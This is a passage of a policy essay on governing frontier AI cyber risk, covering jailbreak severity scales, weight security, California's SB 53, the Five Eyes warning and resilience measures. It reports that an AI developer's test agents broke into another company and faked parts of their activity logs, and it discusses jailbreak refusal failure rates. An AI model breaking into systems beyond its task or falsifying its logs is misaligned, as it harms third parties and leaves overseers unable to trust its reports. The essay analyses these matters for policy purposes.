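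Developers need to recheck a safety argument more often when it relies on safeguards than when it relies on the model's inability to cause harm. A safeguard that works today may fail as soon as someone publishes a way around it, while a model that can't write exploits will remain unable to unless someone improves it.

### Rating jailbreaks

Developers therefore need to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. In November 2026 the Forum published a draft rating system for jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the system's four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

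| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools and models offer | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
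| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The scores add up to an overall rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score sets both a floor and a ceiling on that rating. Suppose a jailbreak scores 3 for scope, deployment and discovery, but 0 for capability gain. Anyone can use it for any task, but it gives them nothing they didn't already have, so the high scores don't make it serious. The floor presumably keeps a jailbreak that unlocks the model's full ability from getting a trivial rating just because it is hard to find.

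A zero doesn't mean that developers should ignore the jailbreak. It means that ordinary security practices are enough to deal with it.

Anthropic had already proposed a similar scale, with four comparable components and overall levels from 0 to 4. Under this scale, reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

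Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's severity depends on timing. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This moving baseline is right for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it could mislead anyone who uses the ratings to track danger. Once criminals have an open-weight model as capable as Astra, a jailbreak of Astra offers them little extra, so its rating falls even though the hospital is in more danger than before.

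The draft is also too new to rely on. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December 2026 and advises against using the system in the meantime. It plans to test the system on a variety of jailbreaks first, according to Kumari in *Explained*.

Gleave says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen when outside testers report jailbreaks, but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act at all. The Forum's shared scale would help with the disputes about severity, but it would need deadlines attached to each rating to address the other two problems.

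### Thresholds that require strong security

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak to misuse it, so many if-then commitments require stronger information security as models become more capable. Painter says security levels from the research organisation RAND have strongly influenced companies' policies. The lower levels match ordinary commercial practice. The third is meant to keep out criminal gangs and other non-state hackers, and the levels above it to stop states.

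Small developers may be unable to afford the required security. Some have reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and Painter heard from one person that meeting the requirements might mean halting all research and moving the entire team onto security. Money may not be enough to reach the highest security levels, since experts disagree about whether a company can defend itself against a determined state.

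A threshold can therefore require something the developer cannot deliver. The developer must then stop work, perhaps for years, or break its commitment. Painter's preferred remedy is to make strong security cheaper before developers reach that point. If a company starts working on security only after a test reveals a dangerous ability, it already has weights worth stealing.

In its August statement, OpenAI promised stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its most capable models, but did not say what kind of attacker these measures would stop. For Astra, this omission matters more than the omission of the exact refusal rate, because anyone who stole the weights would avoid every other safeguard OpenAI described.

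### Does anyone know what "hardened" means?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, criticised the High cyber threshold as vague and the Critical threshold as extremely high. The post also described as unclear how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

This vagueness matters in Astra's case because, without a shared definition of "hardened", nobody can tell whether OpenAI's results on a hardened browser and operating system conflict with Irregular's finding that the model could not defeat "fully hardened" targets. The Forum concedes that there is little agreement on what counts as best practice in security, or on how much help to an attacker is "significant".

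Loose wording can be defended because an exact test goes out of date quickly, and developers might train their models to fall just short of it. Loose wording also let OpenAI act in August before it had complete evidence, though a less cautious company could use the same freedom to avoid a designation. Developers could keep the general wording and also publish a reference target, such as a named browser with every patch installed and every standard protection switched on. They could replace the target each year and retest their older models on the new one.

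The forum post also argued that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when a developer controls access to the model, because small incidents will probably come before large ones and the developer can then withdraw the model. This is partly right, but an exploit that a criminal has already obtained keeps working after the model is withdrawn.

### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests, judged the safeguards and stood to profit from the release. Painter wants outside specialists to review both the tests and how companies interpret them. He says companies can easily slip from exploring what a model can do to implying that they have found the limit. To establish a limit, they would have to set harder and harder tasks until the model failed.

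Developers know their models best, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the most serious rating available, even though this delayed the product. The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, but less than it might seem, because security companies can also take a Critical rating as a sign that the model is very good at the tasks they would buy it for.

Outsiders can compare what companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Such a comparison can reveal weak promises, but it can't reveal whether a company with strong promises made a bad release decision. To judge the decision, someone independent needs access to the model without its safeguards, as AISI had, and to the evidence about the safeguards.

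### Changing the rules during the race

In 2025 Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because a rival had crossed them. They might sometimes have a good argument for doing so, because if a dangerous model is already widely available, another one may add little risk.

The early proposals for if-then commitments let a developer continue in this situation, but only if it told the authorities that the overall risk was now intolerable and called for the state to intervene. Painter's main concern is honesty. Governments may not act if companies keep claiming that everything is under control, but if several companies openly admit that they can't manage the risk alone, governments at least know that they have a coordination problem to solve.

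Press coverage of OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model. In August 2026, when Astra was close to the top threshold, Critical, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. OpenAI had a good reason to revise it, since the Hugging Face attack had exposed dangers in testing models as well as in releasing them. The timing still looks suspicious, and some critics think the industry is weakening its safety standards. However, OpenAI then applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra instead of waiting for a new one.

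To show whether a revision has weakened the rules, the developer can classify its latest model under both the old and new versions and publish any difference in the rating or required safeguards.

### Models that nobody can recall

If people misuse Astra, OpenAI can ban accounts, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, so Goemans and colleagues concluded that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight. A control argument is also much weaker for an open-weight model.

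One company's commitment doesn't bind other companies, either. If the NCSC's Peter Haigh is right that open-weight models will match Astra during 2027, the hospital gang might wait and use one of those models.

A restricted release can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time it gives them. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI has sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. If those patches reach the hospital's servers before a comparable open-weight model reaches the gang, the restriction will have prevented some attacks. If the hospital takes three weeks to install each update, the maintainers need to publish the patches at least three weeks before that model appears.

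## Does describing risks in engineering terms help people agree on policy?

People who disagree about AI's long-term dangers may agree about a specified flaw, test or fix. Someone who fears that AI could wipe out humanity and someone who considers that science fiction can both conclude that a hospital with no offline copy of its patient records needs one. If this hypothesis is right, describing risks in engineering terms could help governments act without first settling the debate over long-term dangers.

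But people can agree about some parts of a problem and not others. The hospital scenario raises at least four questions:

| Agreement about | Question |
|---|---|
| Whether the risk exists | Could four criminals use a model to break into hospitals that are slow to patch? |
| How large it is | How many hospitals would they hit in a year, and how much harm would they do? |
| What to do | Should hospitals keep offline records, should developers restrict their models, or both? |
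| Who pays | Does the money come from hospitals, AI developers, software makers or taxpayers? |

People who agree on one question may still disagree on the next. In the survey on destructive worms, for example, experts and superforecasters considered the same detailed scenario but disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release such a worm.

### Measures that are worth taking anyway

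Steve Newman argues in *AI Could Break Things; Let's Use It As a Wakeup Call* that people too often assume AI policy can advance one goal only by sacrificing another. Most of the harms people fear from AI already exist, so there are known ways to reduce them, many of which society has neglected. His main example is a virus designed with AI. Better ventilation, broad-spectrum vaccines and wastewater monitoring would make such a virus less dangerous and would also help against flu and Covid.

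Newman gives similar examples from cybersecurity. Attackers sometimes trick a mobile phone company into moving an employee's number to a SIM card they control, to receive the employee's login codes. Phone companies could tighten their procedures, or employers could stop sending codes by phone. Newman also criticises security standards that reward box-checking.

He asks people who worry about AI-enabled harm to campaign for these practical fixes as well as for limits on AI. He also asks people who think the worries about cyberattacks are overblown to press the software industry to deal with its old security problems, which would strengthen their own case.

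A simple formula shows when this approach should produce agreement:

Net benefit = *B* + *p* × *D* − *C*

Here *B* is the benefit of a measure if AI changes nothing, *p* is the probability that AI makes the problem much worse, *D* is the extra benefit in that case, and *C* is the cost. In this example with invented figures, a sceptic puts *p* at 1% and a worried person puts it at 50%.

| Measure | *B* | *D* | *C* | Sceptic's net benefit | Worried person's net benefit |
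|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline copy of hospital records | $150,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $55,000 | $300,000 |
| Delaying a powerful model | $0 | $5 billion | $200 million | −$150 million | $2.3 billion |

Both people want the offline copy because it is worth its cost even if AI changes nothing. They disagree about the delay because its value depends entirely on AI. A more detailed description of the delay would persuade the sceptic only if it changed their estimate of *p* or *D*. Newman's approach is therefore useful for finding policies on which the disagreement doesn't matter, but it would work even if nobody described the risks in engineering terms.

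It also doesn't explain why society has neglected these measures. Newman blames institutional inertia for the slow progress against fake caller IDs. Another likely reason is that the people who would pay for a fix are often not the people who would benefit. A phone company pays for more careful checks on SIM transfers, for example, while much of the benefit goes to its customers' employers. Newman hopes that attention to AI will prompt action, but he offers no evidence that it has done so.

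He expects partial solutions, and he isn't sure that anyone can fully address or rule out a superintelligent AI escaping human control. The people most worried about this could support every fix on his list and still want restrictions that the sceptic rejects.

### Experts who agreed on findings but not policies

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest attempt to establish what experts agree on. Nearly 100 experts from 30 countries contributed to the January 2025 edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They sorted risks into malicious use (including cyberattacks), malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses and dependence on a few suppliers. They summarised the evidence and deliberately did not recommend particular policies.

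That restraint probably made agreement easier, since a contributor could accept that AI helps hackers without supporting a licensing system for AI. The report is therefore good evidence that experts agree the risks exist, but weak evidence that they agree on what to do.

One of its best-known passages describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early might adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait, they might be unprepared for a sudden jump in AI's abilities. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the passage in response to critics who thought the evidence too limited to justify regulation. But the passage describes the risks of both choices, so those critics could have quoted it too. A government also has to decide which mistake would be worse in order to choose between acting and waiting.

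### The Five Eyes warning

In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. In it, six officials said they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

The officials recommended five familiar actions, from disconnecting systems that don't need outside access to rehearsing the response to a breach. These were much like the actions the NCSC later advised. The officials also recommended using AI for defence.

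The statement shows agreement that the risk exists and on what ordinary organisations should do about it. It doesn't estimate the number of attacks or the losses, so it shows little about the size of the risk. It proposes no rules for AI developers. It is addressed to the leaders of organisations and describes cyber resilience as their responsibility, which implies that organisations should pay for it themselves. That doesn't help a hospital that cannot afford the work.

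The Five Eyes statement is weak support for the hypothesis that describing risks in engineering terms helps people agree on policy, because the signatories were not divided to begin with. They run security agencies that have shared information for years. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* also notes that the signatories did not specifically cite any secret sources or methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies reached their view from separate evidence or from the same public tests.

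The shared warning did little to settle American policy that month. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the US had banned exports of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026). Stamos, a security specialist, wanted the government to reverse the ban. Lawfare reports that the administration also blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model because of similar cyber risks, then lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

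The American agencies joined their allies in recommending AI for defence ten days after the US government had cut those allies off from two of the strongest models. The five governments agreed that such models could help attackers, but that agreement did not settle whether restricting the models would harm attackers more than defenders.

### What Michael Kratsios accepts and rejects

Michael Kratsios's views are a better test of whether cyber risk can bring opponents together, because he directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in an administration that generally opposes new restrictions on AI. In May 2026 he said that cyber risk "obviously is here now", according to the transcript of Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026).

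He returned to the subject at Startup School 2026, in an interview with Luther Lowe of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Y Combinator (2026) published the recording in August, with a segment titled "Which AI Risks Are Overblown?". Summify's machine-written summary, *Michael Kratsios*, lists cyber and biological risks as his two main concerns, although he reportedly thought people had somewhat exaggerated the biological danger in 2021 and 2022.

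Kratsios agrees with many people who want stricter regulation that the cyber risk exists, and he may also agree with them about testing. In May he said that the federal government needed the ability to evaluate models for cyber, biological and nuclear risks as they improve. His statement is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, which predicts agreement on specified tests, among other things.

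It is less clear that engineering-style framing persuaded him. In the May interview, he mentioned what Anthropic's Mythos model could do and companies that had publicly disclosed flaws it found in their systems. Demonstrations like these may persuade people even when the accompanying description is vague.

Kratsios also rejects much of what supporters of regulation propose. He wants existing agencies to regulate AI within their own fields, as the Food and Drug Administration would for a medical tool. He wants one national framework to replace state AI laws, because start-ups, unlike large companies, can't afford to comply with 50 different laws. According to Summify, he opposes firm red lines and fixed limits on computing power, which quickly become outdated. California has passed a state law that applies above a fixed amount of computing power, so he could oppose it even if he accepted every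 cyber finding behind it.

Others close to the administration take a different view. In September, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, described the alarm about AI as "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He thought companies could manage the risks and were responsible for making their products safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted regulation that covers every American frontier developer, including those unwilling to cooperate. Without a law, the least careful developer can refuse the responsibility that Sacks assigns to it.

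The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* reports that officials were still divided over AI rules in September, despite several widely reported hacks by AI models. It calls Trump's June order on AI cybersecurity "largely toothless". Many of these officials seem to accept that the cyber risk is real but disagree about whether regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. A better description of the hospital attack wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

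### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California provides a longer test, because state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on frontier AI and only the second became law. The first, SB 1047 in 2024, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and, before release, assess its risks and add reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. It would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models and banned the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

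Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said he agreed with Wiener about the need to act before a catastrophe, but wanted regulation based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's abilities. He then convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to implement the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it in 2025.

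The governor rejected a bill, asked for better analysis, received it and signed the next bill, SB 53. Concrete evidence may have helped, but SB 53 also required much less of developers than the rejected bill. They had to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, notify the state of certain incidents and protect whistleblowers. They did not have to be able to shut a model down, and the law set no safety standard that a model had to meet.

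Legislators narrowed the bill again between July and September 2025. The table compares the July version, including the amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed, with the version in the committee's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), which came before the bill went to Newsom.

| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | A model conducts or assists in a cyberattack | A model conducts a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight |
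| Scale of a catastrophe | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| What counts towards that scale | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
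| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Yearly revenue at which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |

Under the July definition of cyber harm, a model that wrote an exploit for the four criminals in the hospital scenario would have been assisting in a cyberattack. The September definition would probably exclude the attack because the criminals direct the model. It may also exclude Vapor Panda's attacks, in which a human operator gave instructions at decision points. The new definition covers agents that act alone, but most of the known victims of AI-assisted attacks were attacked by people.

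The $1 billion requirement excludes most of the remaining cases. SaferAI modeled ransomware damage at about $800,000 per victim, so one incident would need about 1,250 victims to reach $1 billion. Ransomware gangs normally run long campaigns, and the July wording would have let officials add up the victims of a campaign.

The final definition is more specific than the July one and covers less. Wiener's side also gave up independent audits. Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and ended public disclosure of the risks from models that developers use internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that these and other changes were made to address opponents' concerns. Many of the concessions concerned what developers must do and what it would cost them.

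These concessions did not win over everyone. Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were still listed as opponents in September, although some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes. The state Senate's 37–0 vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because senators voted before the July and September amendments.

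We can't tell how much of Newsom's change of mind came from better evidence and how much from a weaker bill. The history fits the engineering hypothesis, but it fits just as well with the ordinary explanation that politicians agree more easily on a less demanding law.

### Why the breach did not trigger SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

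The September 2025 wording helps to explain this. It defines four kinds of reportable incident:

- **Interference with a model's weights** has to cause death or injury. The agents attacked another company's systems, and nobody reported any injuries.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk** requires more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control of a model** also has to cause death or injury. The July 2025 version included financial damage, so it might have covered the breach.
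- **Deception of the developer** counts only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The last category fits best, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, and that test wasn't obviously designed to provoke deception. The state could still have concluded that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. An attack that reveals a serious danger without causing a disaster can therefore go unreported, even though learning from such near misses is one of the main purposes of incident reporting in engineering.

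Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is not neutral, since he wrote the bill, but its yearly outside audits would at least have given someone a chance to notice weak containment. A shutdown ability would have helped only if OpenAI had noticed the attack in time to use it.

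The breach changed some positions. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, and they now want California to strengthen SB 53. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the breach. So even after a documented attack, people who accepted there was a problem still disagreed about which level of government should deal with it.

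### How to test the hypothesis directly

None of these cases isolates the effect of framing, because in each one the evidence, the proposed policy and the people involved changed along with the description. An experiment could hold the policy constant by randomly giving each participant one of two descriptions of it. One would refer to catastrophic AI risk in general, and the other would set out the hospital attack, the security control and a way to test that control. Participants would include people who are worried about AI and people who are sceptical.

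The main result should be how much the second description narrows the gap between the groups:

Narrowing = gap with the general description − gap with the engineering description

| Support for the proposal (invented figures) | Worried people | Sceptics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Engineering description, result A | 92% | 75% | 17 points |
| Engineering description, result B | 98% | 48% | 50 points |

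Result A would support the hypothesis because the gap between the two groups narrows by 33 points. In result B, the engineering description raises support by 8 points in both groups, so the gap stays the same. If a study reported only average support, readers could mistake result B for agreement.

Both descriptions would have to state the same cost and legal duties. Otherwise the researchers would repeat the problem with California's bills, where support might have come from requiring less. They should also test a proposal that sceptics have no other reason to support, such as delaying a model's release. Keeping an offline copy of hospital records would not be a good test, because it would probably be popular however it was described.

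A survey can't show whether people would still agree once they had to negotiate. To find out, researchers could bring sceptics and worried experts together, record their estimates of the risk before and after a structured debate, and ask each side which test result would change its mind. Officials could also take part in an exercise with a fictional breach and a fixed budget. If they all support faster patching but nobody will give up money for it, they still haven't agreed on who pays.

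### Value judgements inside the numbers

Engineering terms can also make a political choice look like a technical one. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) criticise AI developers and AI safety organisations for this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute and write mainly about military and other safety-critical uses of AI.

They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate how many people a reactor might kill and leave the public and its representatives to decide how many deaths are tolerable.

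The decision is difficult because there is more than one reasonable way to add up harm. Under what Starr called an individual value system, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, even though the total days lost are equal. A hospital faces a similar choice when its backup system can either protect a few intensive-care patients or prevent short delays for hundreds of others. Planners who use a risk model that counts only total days of delay have already made that choice, because the model treats one long delay as equal to many short ones that add up to the same total.

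SB 53 contains such a judgement too. The July version treated 100 deaths or serious injuries as equivalent to $1 billion in damage, or $10 million per person, at least for the purpose of defining a catastrophe. When legislators lowered the number of casualties to 50 and left the financial figure alone, the implied value doubled to $20 million. They probably did not intend to put a price on a life, and a reader could easily miss that the definition weighs deaths and injuries against money.

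A harm that isn't on a list of specified risks may get no attention. The International AI Safety Report covers risks to privacy, job losses and dependence on a few AI suppliers. These harms can build up gradually with no attacker and no single point of failure, so they are hard to write as an attack chain. If policymakers fund work only on risks that engineers can specify, they may neglect harms that are just as serious but harder to describe.

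### Engineering language without engineering discipline

Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that AI companies have borrowed safety engineers' vocabulary and changed its meaning. Traditionally, a safety case shows that a particular system meets a safety target, set beforehand, in a particular setting. They criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to produce targets. They also object to promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" when the developer doesn't define the term or state what probability would be acceptable.

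The term "red-teaming" has changed meaning in a similar way. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, the term often means prompting a model to see whether it produces something harmful. A developer can do this without learning whether its own staff would notice an attack.

Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate a real engineering target with Safety Integrity Levels, a standard scale for how reliably a protective function must work. The lowest level allows the function to fail 1 to 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows at most 0.01%. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak test, which would put its refusals at the lowest level. To reach the highest, they would have to fail at least 850 times less often.

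The comparison is rough, because the scale suits equipment that fails at a fairly stable rate, whereas attackers look for a jailbreak that works and then share it. Even so, it shows that OpenAI's judgement of its safeguards lacked a published target failure rate.

Parts of this critique have good replies. An army that buys an AI system can specify where and how it will use the system, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't know everything that criminals will try. Testing broad capabilities is a sensible response to that uncertainty, even if it can't prove that the model is safe. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismissed many concerns about models' capabilities as speculative, which was easier to defend in April 2025 than after AI agents had broken into real companies.

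Some AI researchers have adopted safety engineering's practices as well as its vocabulary. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that safety engineers already use defeaters to guard against one-sided arguments, and the cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues includes them. The critique is therefore a stronger argument for better engineering than for avoiding engineering methods.

It also suggests how to use those methods without hiding the political choices. For the hospital, security specialists could estimate how many operations an attack would cancel with and without an offline copy of the records. The hospital's board, or the government that funds it, would then decide publicly how many cancelled operations are acceptable and who should pay to prevent the rest.

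## How does this approach compare with broader AI and cyber governance?

The risk-by-risk approach starts from named scenarios and attaches tests and safeguards to each one, so it depends on having a good list. For example, a hospital board can decide how many cancelled operations it would accept from an attack only if somebody has described that attack. Broader governance includes measures that don't start from named scenarios. Governments can put general duties on AI developers, prepare society for all kinds of attack or enforce security standards, and rival companies or countries can agree to hold back.

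### What a list of threats leaves out

Cybersecurity specialists had several ways to look for gaps in their defences before frontier AI. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) compares three of them for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

| Method | What it starts from | Main strength | What it tends to miss |
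|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Work an organisation must do whatever the threat, such as governance and protection against insiders | Gives some protection against unknown threats | Which work matters most, and which threats it covers |
| Lifecycle | The stages of building, releasing and running a model | Catches problems early | Work that cuts across the stages, and what outsiders do |
| Threat-based | The methods attackers use | Matches defences to attacks | Anything without an attacker |

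The hospital scenario is threat-based, because it starts with four criminals and follows their steps. That method would probably have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, where an AI developer's own test agents did the damage. A lifecycle review would have covered the testing stage, including how well the developer isolated its agents. But it concentrates on the developer, so it wouldn't reveal that a hospital takes three weeks to install an update. A functional checklist would include incident response, which helps in both cases, but a hospital with two IT staff couldn't use it to decide whether to work on that or on patching first.

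Ee and colleagues applied the functional and lifecycle methods to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found large gaps in risk management culture, in reviews that tie release to risk assessment results, and in monitoring and incident response after release. They advised developers to begin with the functional method, because it had the most detailed guidance, and to build up the others alongside it. They also recommended that CISA assess how frontier AI affects the country's ten most vulnerable critical functions at least every one or two years. That interval now looks too long, since OpenAI went from its first High cyber rating to its first Critical one in about seven months.

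### General duties on developers

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have two more years to comply for models already on the market. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine developers began in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

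New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Every developer must publish a basic report on each covered model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, register with the state and regularly summarise the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

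The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times New York's higher figure. However, New York is expanding its capacity to investigate. A new state office will oversee the law, and a new research centre will evaluate AI systems and help review developers' frameworks. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) also describes a specialist unit that the state's attorney general created in November.

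Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers reports that it has similar requirements and adds independent safety audits, which California's legislators removed from SB 53.

The American laws mostly require developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this kind of mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer can update its rules to cover a newly discovered kind of attack without waiting for new legislation, but it can also comply by setting weak rules and following them.

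Congress could still override parts of these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the New York and Illinois laws. One of the bill's sponsors now wants a version that would keep stronger state laws in force. As of late November 2026, Congress had passed neither version.

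A strong federal law would face other obstacles. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* openly advocates action, but the vote thresholds it cites are straightforward. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto.

### Resilience outside the AI companies

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) argues that rules for developers can't stop skilled people from misusing AI, because safeguards on closed models are only modestly effective and open-weight models are already useful to attackers. Rescorla therefore wants policy to focus on what happens after someone misuses a model. An OpenAI official also said that even mid-tier models give attackers a real advantage, in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing,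 OpenAI says* (2026).

Restrictions can still help. Rescorla expects rules on mainstream services to reduce the production of fake sexual images by making it harder, even though he cites research suggesting that after a large site for such images closed, its users moved elsewhere and total activity didn't fall. Restrictions probably work less well against hacking, since a gang that expects a large ransom has more reason to look for another AI model.

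His two highest priorities are the software in critical systems, including hospitals, and widely used open-source software with no large company behind it. He wants governments to identify the most important systems, publish guidance and pay for work that their owners can't afford.

Rescorla also discusses using AI to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent whole classes of mistakes. Such rewrites used to cost too much. In 2026 the developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used Anthropic's Fable model to translate it into Rust, a safer language, in under two weeks. But people can't easily review so much new code, so Rescorla treats the security of large rewrites as an open question.

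Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also favour resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, so much of the defence has to happen where the email is received. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because society would then depend on those companies never failing.

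If careful organisations such as the hospital adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, attackers could stay ahead of them for years. Criminals have no procurement rules to follow or patients to protect, and several groups adopted ARTEX within months of its publication.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, divides responses to harmful uses of AI into those that avoid the use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For the hospital, police could arrest the gang before it attacks, IT staff could disconnect services that don't need the internet, and an offline copy of patient records could keep the wards open after a break-in. Offline records are useful whoever attacks and whichever model they use, so this kind of resilience works well against unexpected attacks.

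Resilience depends on having time to repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and AI can shorten that time. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion article by a cybersecurity researcher, describes a fairly orderly case, the PHP flaws of October 2026. People using AI models found the flaws and reported them in August, which gave PHP's maintainers two months to prepare a repair. Even so, Amazon saw an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before they became public, and attackers used them in several countries within days. The article warns that criminals who found such flaws with an open-weight model would give the maintainers no notice.

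### Security standards with inspections

Security rules are already enforced in many dangerous industries. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) examined seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies or industry groups set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough security.

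The successful regimes combined four elements:

- an overseer with authority, money and expertise
- clear security requirements
- checks on whether companies meet them, such as audits
- penalties, or the loss of a benefit such as permission to sell to the government.

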